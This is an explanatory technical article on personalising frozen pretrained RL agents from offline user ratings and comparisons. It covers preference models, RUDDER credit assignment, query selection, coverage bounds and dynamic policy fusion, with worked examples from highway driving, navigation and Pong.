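# Personalising Frozen Pretrained Agents from Offline User Feedback

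## What it means to personalise an agent without retraining it

Personalising an agent means adjusting how it does a task so that the result suits a particular person. The agents here are programs that repeatedly observe a situation and act until the task ends, such as a robot arm's controller, a driving program or a chatbot that operates other software. Their developers have already trained them, often at great expense, and they work. But the developers chose the goal, and a user may also care about something else.

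*Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2024) describes an agent trained in a small driving simulator to get through highway traffic as fast as possible without hitting anything. The paper then considers a passenger who prefers the third lane. The agent can already drive in that lane, but nothing in its training favours staying there, and it spent about 11 of the 50 time steps in each drive there.

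Reinforcement learning trains agents by rewarding what they do, and the car example illustrates most of its standard terms. The **state** is the information the agent receives at one moment, here 26 numbers that give the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and the current lane. An **action** is a move the agent can make, which here means changing lane, speeding up, slowing down or doing nothing. After each action, the agent receives a **reward**, a number that is higher for speed and lower for a collision. The **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A **trajectory** is the sequence of states and actions from one drive. A **Q-value**, written Q(s, a), estimates the total reward still to come if the agent takes action a in state s. A policy can use Q-values by giving actions with higher values higher probability, or by always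 choosing the action with the highest value.

**KL divergence** measures how far one policy departs from another. For two sets of action probabilities p and q in the same state,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · ln [p(a) / q(a)],

where the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose the original policy keeps its lane with probability 0.8 and moves right with probability 0.2, while the personalised one does each half the time. The divergence of the new policy from the old is then about 0.22. (Swap the two and it is about 0.19, so the order matters.) Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy takes an action to which the old one gives no probability at all, the divergence is infinite. A method that keeps this number small therefore also keeps the agent within its *support*, the set of behaviours to which the original policy gives more than negligible probability.

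### Two conditions

The first condition is that personalisation does not change the base weights, which are the numbers in the policy's network set during training. Other components may still learn, and most methods train a small separate model of the user's preferences.

The other condition is that adaptation involves no new trials in the environment. After the feedback arrives, nobody personalises the agent by running it and learning from the outcome. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) sets out the strict version, in which there is no new interaction, no new data collection and no retraining of the actor (the policy) at deployment.

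This second condition concerns learning and leaves open where the recorded behaviour came from. In the highway case, the researchers drew 2,000 trajectories from those saved during the original training, so they needed no new simulated driving. A simulated passenger, which was just a counting rule, scored each trajectory by how often it met the preference. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, needed a running robot. People watched it attempt to insert plugs and took over when it went wrong, for roughly two to five seconds per episode, over 50 episodes for each task. The researchers trained a preference model on those recordings only afterwards. The strict wording of Hossain and colleagues would exclude this, since people gathered the data for the purpose. The looser reading seems more useful, because once the recordings exist the learning is the same in both cases.

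The condition also allows evaluation, which nearly always involves running the agent, because those runs measure the adaptation and are not used to produce it. Tang and colleagues tested each method in 50 real trials per task. Palattuparambil and colleagues ran their finished driving agent in the simulator, where it spent 29.9 of 50 steps in the third lane, up from 10.9. Its task score was 39.3, compared with 40.3 before, and it did not collide more often than before.

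Tuning can adapt an agent by trial and error even when its weights stay frozen, which is easy to overlook. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved a robot policy's success rate by adding a fixed vector to its internal signals, without changing any weights. They changed only one or two settings, but they chose them by trial and error, testing five vector strengths on each task with 20 runs apiece and, on some tasks, the opposite direction as well.

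### Why anyone would accept them

The obvious reason to avoid retraining an agent for each user is the resources it takes. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider that fine-tunes a whole language model for each user must keep a complete copy of the model per user. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls training a separate model for every user infeasible. On a phone, the limit is memory. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts a high-end handset at 12 to 16 GB for everything it runs. The weights of one on-device language model take 3.2 GB of that, and fine-tuning needs far more memory than running the model.

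Trial and error is also risky, because an agent that learns this way has to make some mistakes. A car that learned a passenger's lane preference by experiment would make them in traffic. *TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for using only recorded data in healthcare, finance and robotics.

A firm that buys a trained policy may also never have had its training data, and Hossain and colleagues list restricted data among the reasons a policy cannot be retrained. However, the highway method assumes that the original training trajectories are still available, so an owner without them cannot use it as described.

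The last reason not to retrain is that any change to a tested and approved policy may mean testing and approving it again. This work is becoming more formal for cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. *Dejavu* (2025), which adds a small correcting module to a frozen robot policy, gives a related engineering concern as one motive: once the main network drifts, it is hard to guarantee the same behaviour across deployments and hardware.

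Keeping an agent's weights frozen does not settle whether the law treats the personalised version as a new system. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the preamble to the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new, and needs a new conformity assessment, whenever a change may affect its compliance. The recital's examples are a change of operating system or software architecture, either of which can leave the weights unchanged. An add-on that alters when a machine brakes could plausibly count as such a change. The recital makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. It therefore seems sensible to have the permitted range of personalisation assessed along with the base policy.

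Accepting both conditions does not guarantee an improvement. Hossain and colleagues steered frozen policies for simulated walking and running robots towards revised goals, in twelve combinations of robot and goal. Even with the best-performing settings, steering beat the untouched policy in only four combinations, tied with it in five and did worse in three. All three failures came when the new goal put most weight on speed, where the policy was already close to its limit.

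### The alternatives

The most direct alternative is to write a new reward, speed plus time in the third lane, and train again. But a passenger who can tell which of two drives was nicer can hardly say how much reward time in that lane should earn compared with a little extra speed. Training from scratch would also require a great many new drives. Fine-tuning an existing policy can need far less data. *ChairNav* (2026) describes fine-tuning a wheelchair navigation policy on recordings of one user taking over the controls. The new policy predicted the preferred path more accurately than the original on that user's data, but its average position error on general driving data rose from 0.213 to 0.237 metres, while its sideways error hardly changed. The loss was small, but it affected a shared skill, and a provider would have to check for it again with every user.

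In online learning from feedback, the user gives feedback while the agent is running. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, had a robot arm carry a cube to a plate, with a preference for a high path that would clear an obstacle. In each round the arm made 50 attempts, and the researchers picked out those closest to the preference and trained the policy on them. After three rounds the cube's peak height had risen from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. No offline method could reliably produce this result, because the starting policy took such high paths rarely or never, so its recorded attempts would have included few or none for a user to prefer. In simulation, the more aggressive steering also lowered task success by 20 to 30 per cent. The third-lane passenger doesn't need online learning, since the car already spends a fifth of its time in that lane, but a passenger who wanted something the car never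 does would need it.

A system can learn online without changing its base weights. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) wraps a frozen language-model agent in a small statistical layer that updates after each piece of user feedback, so it meets the condition that the base model stay frozen but not the condition that learning happen offline.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning handles competing wishes during training. Each goal gets its own reward, and a weighted sum combines them:

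r_w = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_m r_m, with the weights adding up to 1.

A car might put most weight on speed when its owner is late and on saving energy otherwise. This works well if the developers foresaw the goals. Li and colleagues note that most existing approaches need the preference weights at training time, and that adding a goal usually means retraining the whole agent. Their system trains a separate planner for each goal and mixes the planners when the user states the weights, so it doesn't need the weights during training, and adding a goal requires training only a new planner. In the highway simulator, Palattuparambil and colleagues gave a multi-objective learner both the driving reward and one derived from the passenger's scores. It spent 11.6 steps in the third lane, hardly more than the original agent. This was a single baseline with a simple weighted sum, so the result is little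 evidence of how well the approach could work with careful tuning.

### Small adapters: a borderline case

Language-model developers often personalise a frozen model by adding a small set of weights, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If a layer multiplies its input x by a large matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to W, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. Training adjusts only B and A. According to Guan and colleagues, such additions amount to less than one per cent of the model's parameters.

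Papers disagree about whether a model with a LoRA adapter is still frozen, and sometimes a single paper describes it both ways. Augenstein and colleagues class LoRA among the ways to adapt a model without adjusting its parameters, but also write that their approach modifies the base model "via weights (the LoRA)". Both descriptions are fair. The base weights W have not changed, and deleting the adapter's update BA restores the original model exactly. Yet the layer now behaves as though its weights were W + BA, which amounts to a different network for each user. Whether this counts as frozen is partly a matter of convention. Adapters are best treated as a close relative of frozen-policy methods and their natural competitor, which is how Ng and colleagues use LoRA in their experiments. Adapters trained on recorded data do meet the second condition.

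Private adapters take little storage for one user but much more for a large population. *SPRInG* (2026) reports about 6.2 MB per adapter, while *User as Engram* (2026), using a different set-up, estimates 14.2 TB for a million users. *User as Engram* also found that private adapters made answers worse for 85 per cent of users on a plain language model, and for at most 20 per cent on four models trained to follow instructions. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared a private adapter of 4.19 million parameters with a scheme that fits only eight numbers per user and shares everything else. The eight-number scheme did better on all six tasks. The classification problem remains, however, because the user's history also selects which shared low-rank updates the model applies.

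### Where a frozen agent can still change

If the weights cannot move, there remain three places to intervene.

One is the choice among the policy's outputs. *JevVLA* (2026) scores candidate actions from a frozen robot policy, and the robot carries out the selected one. A chatbot can similarly sample several complete replies and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calls a sequence-level method. The highway agent also belongs here because it picks each action by multiplying the original policy's probabilities by those of a second policy built from the passenger's scores.

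Another way to personalise a frozen agent is to change its input. A familiar example is a written instruction in a chatbot's prompt. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) adds a visual prompt to a robot's camera view, so that a frozen policy can fetch "my" pen holder and leave the others. *MATES* (2026) alters the observations that reach a policy trained to act alone, so that it can work among other agents. Ng and colleagues fit a latent vector, a short list of numbers that the model takes as an extra input, to the user's comparisons.

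The remaining place to intervene is the sampling process. Many robot policies produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. *VG-Steer* (2026) explains that guidance nudges each step in a direction supplied by a second objective. Language models build a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a scoring function can shift the probabilities before each token. The internal steering of Lei and colleagues is the hardest method to place in this three-way division. Their vector enters between the layers of the network, so it is neither an input nor a choice among finished outputs. Sampling is the closest category because the vector acts while the policy is producing an action.

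## Turning a user's ratings and comparisons into a preference model

Most ways of personalising a frozen agent depend on a preference model, a function that scores behaviour by how well it suits one user. Developers fit this model to the user's feedback on recorded behaviour, and the form of the feedback affects how much the model can learn and how much work the user has to do.

### What users can tell a system about a recording

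A user can give each trajectory a number. If one drive scores 30 and another scores 11, the scores show which one the user prefers and by how much. But people find it hard to score drives consistently. Palattuparambil and colleagues warn that a real person would tire, and might score a drive higher or lower depending on the ones they had just watched.

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, argue that people typically find it much easier to pick the better of two trajectories than to give detailed reward labels or near-perfect demonstrations. But each choice provides little information, since a passenger who picks drive A may like it slightly more or vastly more than drive B. Some systems also accept a tie, which Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, record as 0.5, halfway between the labels for the two choices.

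A correction, in which the user takes over the controls, shows where the agent went wrong and what the user would have done there. Neither scores nor comparisons show this directly. To make corrections, however, the user must be present, attentive and able to do the task. In the plug-insertion recordings of Tang and colleagues, people took over for only a few seconds per episode but had to watch every episode. A developer can turn a correction into a comparison by treating the user's actions as preferred to the agent's.

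Palattuparambil and colleagues call rating every action unintuitive and mentally taxing for users. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to reduce this burden for an agent that learns while running: users are asked only about the steps where the agent is most uncertain.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

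P(A preferred to B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts any difference into a probability, and equal scores give 0.5. To fit the scores, a program adjusts them to reduce the loss

L = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)],

where y is 1 if the user chose A and 0 if the user chose B.

Suppose the model currently gives drive A, mostly in the third lane, a score of 2.0 and drive B, mostly in the first lane, a score of 0.5. The predicted probability that the passenger picks A is σ(2.0 − 0.5), or about 0.82. If she picks A, the loss is 0.20 and training widens the gap slightly. If she picks B, the loss is 1.70 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about four and a half times as large. A tie would pull the two scores together.

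Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the passenger's answer equally well. The developer therefore can't tell from comparisons whether she finds either drive acceptable. This doesn't matter if the agent only ranks options, but it can if the model scores single steps and trajectories differ in length. Adding 1 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between two 50-step drives, but it gives a full drive 20 extra points relative to one that ends in a crash at step 30. Subtracting 1 would shift the scores 20 points in favour of the crash. Researchers usually compare segments of equal length, which leaves this constant undetermined, so the developer has to set it another way.

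The size of the gap between two fitted scores is also easy to misread, because it partly measures how consistently someone answers, which is not quite the same as how much they care. If the passenger picks A 82 times out of 100, the fitted gap settles at about 1.5. If she always picks A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training keeps widening it unless the developer penalises large scores or stops early.

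### Which steps earned the score

A user judges a whole drive, but the agent chooses one action at a time. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps were responsible for the drive's score. The usual approach is to assume that the score is a sum of rewards for single steps, and to fit those rewards so that their sums predict the user's ratings and comparisons. If a user prefers a drive that had both gentle braking and time in the third lane, that one comparison can't show which they liked, but many comparisons can, if some drives have one without the other.

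Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out what this costs. For n labelled trajectories of H steps each, their method's error is at most of the order

H² √(C / n),

ignoring logarithmic terms, where C measures how well the recordings cover the best behaviour. Labels for every step would remove one factor of H. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate using one score per trajectory. For a fixed error, doubling the length of a drive can therefore multiply the number of labels needed by 16. With comparisons in place of scores, their guarantee has the same dependence on H, C and n and changes only in its constants, which is encouraging given how much easier comparisons are for users.

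If a user reports only whether a drive passed or failed, and a drive passes only when every step is right, Ren and Xie show that a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps. For 50 steps, that is about 10¹⁵. This is a worst case, but it is a good reason to ask for graded scores or comparisons of short segments.

### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) assigns credit to each step of a trajectory by predicting the trajectory's final score. It uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The network is trained on completed trajectories whose scores are known. It receives the state and action at each step, then predicts the final score. The reward for a step is the change it causes in the prediction.

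Suppose a passenger gives a five-step drive a score of 3, and the successive predictions are 1.0, 1.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 2.8. The step rewards are then 1.0, 0, 0.9, −0.1 and 1.0. The second step left the prediction unchanged, while the third and fifth, perhaps moves into the favoured lane, received most of the credit. The rewards add up to the last prediction, 2.8, because the earlier predictions cancel in the sum. RUDDER adds the missing 0.2 as a correction at the end so that the total matches the passenger's score.

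Every trajectory keeps its total, so the policy that is best under the original scores is also best under the step rewards, even if the network divides the credit badly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove this and add that a good division makes learning much faster. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) likewise says that the step rewards add up to the correct total by construction, but only "ideally" fall on the steps that predict the outcome.

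The network can divide the credit badly through what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. If the state included a counter of steps spent in the third lane, the network could predict the score from the counter in the final state alone, and only the last step would get credit. RUDDER addresses this by giving the network the change between successive states, so that no single input sums up the past. It also uses an LSTM, whose memory lets it keep its prediction unchanged until something relevant happens. An ordinary network would have to predict the score afresh at every step, and its errors would look like rewards. RUDDER has trouble with very long sequences and can still produce spurious rewards.

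Palattuparambil and colleagues used RUDDER to build the preference model for their driving agent, training the LSTM on the 2,000 trajectories that their counting rule had scored. The rule counted visits as negative when the preference was to avoid a lane, and added the positive and negative counts when the preference was mixed. In the video game Pong, where a game can last 1,000 steps, they trained the LSTM on 50-step snippets and scored each snippet separately.

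RUDDER was designed to supply rewards for training a new policy, but Palattuparambil and colleagues read the network's predictions directly as Q-values. In each state the network predicts a final score for every possible action, and the actions with higher predictions become more likely. The predictions include the score the drive has already earned, but this is the same for every action and doesn't affect the choice. Using the predictions directly saves a round of training, but the guarantee about optimal policies no longer holds, because it applies to an agent trained on the step rewards. A wrong prediction about an action also changes what the car does straight away, and the recordings only show the action the agent took.

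The counting rule was an easy test because its score is a sum over steps, each step's contribution depends only on the current lane, and the lane is one of the network's inputs. The preferences of a passenger who dislikes being overtaken just after changing lanes would be harder to learn. The number of labels is also a problem. Labelling 2,000 drives at 15 seconds each would take one person more than eight hours, and Palattuparambil and colleagues report that their method performs worse with fewer labels.

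### When luck gets the credit

Adding up step rewards can rank actions wrongly even if every answer the user gives is correct. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small gamble. A risky action leads to a good state 10 per cent of the time and a bad one 90 per cent of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. In four comparisons, the user prefers a lucky gamble to the safe choice twice, a lucky gamble to an unlucky one once, and the safe choice to an unlucky gamble once. All four answers are reasonable, but lucky gambles are far more common in these comparisons than they are when the risky action is actually taken. Over 500 training runs, the standard model reproduced every answer but still rated the risky action above the safe one almost half the time.

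Hindsight preference learning addresses this by making the reward for an action depend on what happened next, so the model learns that a gamble was good given that it succeeded. To score an action in general, the method averages this reward over the likely futures, which a second network estimates from the much larger set of unlabelled recordings. Since nine gambles in ten end badly, the average favours the safe action, and the method consistently favoured it in the same 500 runs.

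On benchmarks with real human labels, the method usually did better than summed rewards. It scored 70.9 against 14.1 on a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, but 64.1 against 69.5 on one of the walking tasks. These scores come from new policies trained on the learned rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about frozen agents. The flaw probably affects frozen agents too, because a preference model that learned from a few lucky overtakes would overrate overtaking however it was used to influence the car.

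Kang and colleagues question whether one number per step can capture a user's taste. They search for a vector that makes a policy behave as the user prefers, without learning a reward. The policy is trained to take this vector as an extra input.

### Choosing what to ask

If a user will answer only ten or twenty questions, the choice of recordings to show them matters. Shin and colleagues were early in making that choice from a fixed dataset. Their program trained several reward models on the answers so far, drew random pairs of snippets from the recordings and picked the pair on which the models disagreed most. If a fraction p of the models ranks the first snippet higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p). An even split gives 0.25 and a nine-to-one split gives 0.09, so a pair that splits the models evenly is the better one to ask about. They also tried information gain, which is high when each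 model makes a confident prediction but the predictions conflict.

When a program answered the questions, ten comparisons chosen by disagreement in a simple maze brought a newly trained policy to 93.5 per cent of the performance possible with the true reward, compared with 78.2 per cent for randomly chosen pairs. Choosing by disagreement gave better results than random choice on four of five tasks, and worse results on the fifth, a traffic-merging problem. In another experiment, one of the researchers answered the questions, and the agent learned to circle a maze anticlockwise, although every recording showed it travelling between random points.

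Shin and colleagues also found that many standard benchmarks hardly test preference learning. When they replaced all the rewards in a dataset with zero or another constant, the trained policies often did about as well as they had with the original rewards, especially if the recordings came from an expert. A policy may therefore score well on such a benchmark even if the preference model contributed nothing to its performance.

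Later work casts doubt on choosing questions by how much the reward models disagree. The models may disagree about behaviour that no user would want, such as which of two crashes is worse, and resolving that doesn't help the agent. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for questions that narrow down the best policy. They estimate each trajectory's value under each reward model, then pick the pair of trajectories whose gap in value differs most between models. With ten comparisons per task, this rule came first on all seven robot tasks in their ablation, though on one task it led by only half a point. Choosing by disagreement beat random choice on three of the seven tasks and lost on four.

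*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that choosing comparison pairs at random is hard to improve on when modern language models learn from comparisons of their own newly generated answers. This is probably because a strong model's candidate answers are already varied and relevant, so any pair is reasonable to ask about. For controllers that plan a few moves ahead, however, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) found that selecting recorded pairs for both uncertainty and variety can beat random choice.

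*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) has the user compare simulated trajectories instead of only recorded ones. Its method, Sim-OPRL, first uses the recordings to train a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then trains one policy for each reward model consistent with the user's answers, runs these policies in the learned environment and shows the user the two simulated trajectories whose comparison is most uncertain. This still counts as offline learning because the agent never acts in the real environment. The method is optimistic about rewards, since a policy that might suit the user is worth asking about, and pessimistic about the environment, since a simulation far from the recordings is probably wrong.

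In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed about 225 comparisons to get within 20 points of the best possible score of 100. Choosing the most uncertain recorded pairs took about 642. A method that could experiment in the real environment needed only 75, about a third as many as Sim-OPRL. Pace and colleagues also suggest that a hospital might prefer to show doctors synthetic patients rather than real records. With a frozen agent, Sim-OPRL may waste comparisons on behaviour that its newly trained policies can produce but the frozen one can't. Limiting the simulated policies to small departures from the frozen one would avoid this.

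### How well the recordings cover what the user wants

The C in Ren and Xie's formula is a coverage coefficient. To compute it, take each combination of state and action, divide how often the wanted policy would produce it by how often the recordings contain it, and keep the largest ratio:

C = max over (s, a) of [frequency under the wanted policy / frequency in the recordings].

Suppose a passenger wants to be in the third lane 60 per cent of the time, and the recorded drives are in it 20 per cent of the time. Considering lanes alone, C is 3. If she instead wants to spend half her time in a lane that appears in one recorded step out of a thousand, C is 500 and, by the formula, reaching the same accuracy takes about 170 times as many labelled drives. If the lane never appears, C is infinite, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement is impossible without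 further assumptions.

Asking the user more questions doesn't make up for missing recordings. In the analysis by Pace and colleagues, the error is the sum of two parts, one that shrinks with more recorded steps and one that shrinks with more comparisons. Poor coverage increases both parts when the program picks its questions from the recordings. Sim-OPRL simulates the trajectories it needs to ask about, which removes the coverage factor from the part that depends on comparisons, but its simulator still depends on the recordings. Yang and colleagues derive a similar sum for a theoretical version of their method.

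The recordings need to cover only the behaviour the user wants, not everything the agent could do. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) relies on this weaker condition for policies that are penalised for departing from a reference policy. It also notes that several recent analyses take the reference policy to be the one that produced the data. A frozen agent personalised from its own recordings is in a similar situation, because if the personalised policy stays near the original, most of what it does will already be in the data.

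These theorems apply to learners that can train a new policy. The recordings of Shin and colleagues, for example, contained no anticlockwise circuit, but they contained the separate moves that make one up, and training could join them. Even with a perfect preference model, a frozen policy could not do this if it gave those moves almost no probability where they were needed.

In a small test problem, Pace and colleagues found that their method generally needed fewer comparisons the closer the recorded behaviour was to the best possible. Perfect recordings were the exception, because they were so alike that comparing them taught the model little. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that, when a system keeps collecting comparisons, a developer can work out before training which data to gather to keep coverage near its best in every later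 round. A developer who expects to personalise an agent later could keep the varied and clumsy attempts from its original training, as the highway method requires, along with recordings of the finished agent.

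## Combining the frozen policy with a preference policy

An agent that follows only the preference model loses much of what it learned in training. When Palattuparambil and colleagues trained a highway agent on the passenger's scores alone, it spent 31.8 of 50 steps in the third lane but crashed in about three drives out of ten, compared with fewer than one in ten for the original agent. The usual remedy is to multiply each of the frozen policy's action probabilities by a factor that grows with the preference score.

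### The formula

Take a single state, and let u(a) be the preference model's score for action a. The developer wants a policy π with a high average score that stays close to the frozen one:

maximise Σ π(a) u(a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_frozen).

The number β is the price of departing from the frozen policy. The solution is

π_new(a) = π_frozen(a) · exp(u(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for u(a) and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

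β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_new).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_new, so π_new is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a frozen driving policy keeps its lane with probability 0.8 and moves right with probability 0.2, and the passenger's model scores these actions 0 and 1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54, so the car moves right with probability 0.40. Lowering β to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.65, and raising β to 5 reduces it to 0.23, close to the frozen policy's 0.2.

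The formula handles one state at a time, so the score has to include an action's later effects, as a Q-value does. A score for the current step alone would not steer a car towards a lane it can reach only by crossing another.

The formula also describes systems that never calculate it. *Experience as a Compass* (2026) uses it to explain what happens when language-model agents draw on a library of past experience in their prompts. The library shifts the probabilities of the agents' outputs, and the frozen model limits the size of the shift.

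Some methods start from a complete preference policy ρ, derived from the user's feedback alone, and combine the two as a *product of experts*:

π_new(a) ∝ π_frozen(a)^α · ρ(a)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 1 the product of experts is the frozen policy, and lower values give the preference policy more influence. It minimises α · KL(π ‖ π_frozen) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ ρ), so it balances two policies, whereas the earlier formula balanced a policy against a score. The two rules are nearly equivalent. If the score is ln ρ(a) and β = α/(1 − α), the product of experts is the earlier solution raised to the power α and rescaled. Raising probabilities to a power below 1 makes them more even but keeps their order, so an agent that always takes its most probable action behaves identically under both rules.

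With α = 0.5, the product becomes √(π_frozen · ρ), the geometric mean of the two policies. Palattuparambil and colleagues use this rule in dynamic policy fusion.

### Two policies from two sets of values

Dynamic policy fusion starts from two sets of Q-values. The trained agent supplies Q, and the network trained with RUDDER on the user's scores supplies Q′. Each set becomes a Boltzmann policy:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T), where the sum runs over all actions b.

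T is the temperature. When it is low, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-value action, and when it is high, all actions are almost equally likely. The task policy has a fixed temperature, T_task. The preference policy has its own temperature, T_pref, and raising it gives the user's preferences less weight.

Palattuparambil and colleagues set two requirements for the combination. First, if the user wants what the agent already does, fusing the two policies should change nothing. Multiplying the policies fails this requirement because squaring probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rescaling gives 0.94 and 0.06. Second, the fused policy should give probability only to actions that both policies could take. Averaging the policies fails this requirement because an action that the frozen policy would never take still gets half the probability that the preference policy gives it. The geometric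 mean meets both requirements.

In the experiments, though, the agent never sampled from the fused policy. It always took the action with the highest fused probability, and taking a square root doesn't change which number is largest. The geometric mean and the plain product would have picked the same action at every step, so the results say nothing about the argument for one over the other. Under either rule, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

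Q(a)/T_task + Q′(a)/T_pref.

This is the exponential formula again, with Q′ as the score and T_pref as β. The fusion is dynamic because T_pref changes during the episode.

### Why a fixed mixture goes in circles

In one test problem, an agent must reach a target, and the user would like it to pass through a particular region on the way. The counting rule adds a point for every step spent in that region, so the preference values favour returning to it however often the agent has already been there. With fixed temperatures, the agent weighs the two aims the same way on each return. If the preference outweighed the target the first time, it will do so again, and the agent circles until time runs out. Palattuparambil and colleagues observed this in their fixed-temperature agent.

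The agent needs to account for what it has already done. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, where they steer a frozen policy towards treating several groups fairly. They measure fairness with a weighted sum of the groups' totals that gives the worst-off group the largest weight. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent can give one more point to either of two groups. If the totals so far are 10 and 2, helping the second group gives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1, and helping the first gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 11 = 4.7. If the totals are 2 and 10, helping the first group is better, even though nothing else about the situation has changed.

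Siddique and colleagues therefore give their scoring network the running totals as an extra input, then multiply the frozen policy's probabilities by a factor based on the network's scores. They report large gains in fairness with little loss of ordinary reward. The method requires observing each group's reward while the agent runs. It also requires training the scoring network on runs of the frozen policy with some exploration added, which a strict ban on new trials would rule out.

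### The temperature rule

Palattuparambil and colleagues use a simpler memory, a running total g of how well the agent has served the user so far. RUDDER gives each action a reward, and the program subtracts the average reward over all the actions available in that state. An action that suits the user better than average raises g, and a worse one lowers it. The subtraction matters most when the user wants to avoid something, because all the rewards would then be zero or negative and g could never rise without it.

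The total sets the temperature of the preference policy:

T_pref = max(T_min, T_max / (1 + exp(−(g − η)))).

When g is well above the threshold η, the temperature approaches T_max and the task dominates the choice of action. When g is well below η, the temperature falls to T_min and the preference strongly influences that choice.

For example, a car can stay in its lane, with a task value of 1.0, or change lane, with a task value of 0.8. The preference values are 0 and 1 respectively, T_task is 0.6, T_max is 5, T_min is 0.3 and η is 0.

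| Running total g | T_pref | Task policy (stay / change) | Preference policy (stay / change) | Fused policy (stay / change) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.18 / 0.82 | change |
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.51 | change |
| 3 | 4.76 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.48 | stay |

Staying in lane scores (1.0 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.33 higher than changing on the task, and changing scores 1/T_pref higher than staying on the preference. The car stops changing lane once T_pref passes 3, which happens when g reaches about 0.4.

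The rule cannot switch a preference off. At g = η the temperature is already half of T_max, so serving the user further can at most double it, which halves the weight of the preference. If the preference values in the example differed by 2 instead of 1, the car would change lane even at the maximum temperature, and it could circle just as it does with a fixed mixture. The developer therefore has to choose T_max to suit the scale of the preference values.

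The rule also assumes that a user who has had some of what they want needs less of it. This is reasonable when the user wants to visit a place on the way to a target, but not for the third-lane passenger, who wants to stay in that lane throughout. The longer the car is in the third lane, the less weight the rule gives her preference. This may have done little harm in the highway tests because the task policy does not strongly disfavour the third lane, so even a weak preference can change the choice of lane.

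### Results in three simulated tasks

Palattuparambil and colleagues compared dynamic fusion with the original agent, an agent trained only on the preference, and a new agent trained on an equal mix of the two rewards. In the navigation task they also tested fusion at a fixed temperature. These are the results when the user preferred a region, a lane or a paddle position:

| Method | Navigation: steps in region (of 20) | Navigation score | Highway: steps in third lane (of 50) | Highway score | Pong: time in region | Pong score |
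|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.09 | 1.00 | 10.9 | 40.3 | 8% | 0.57 |
| Preference only | 6.55 | 0.01 | 31.8 | 28.5 | 90% | 0.00 |
| Mixed rewards | 9.58 | 0.00 | 11.6 | 38.1 | 42% | 0.00 |
| Fixed fusion | 3.79 | 0.60 | – | – | – | – |
| Dynamic fusion | 1.46 | 1.00 | 29.9 | 39.3 | 56% | 0.48 |

The navigation score is the share of episodes in which the agent reached its target. Fixed fusion scored 0.60 with the best temperature the researchers tried, which was half of T_max, and only 0.28 with the temperature fixed at its minimum. The dynamic rule also starts at half of T_max but scored 1.00. The improvement from 0.60 therefore comes from letting the temperature change, and it is the clearest evidence for the method.

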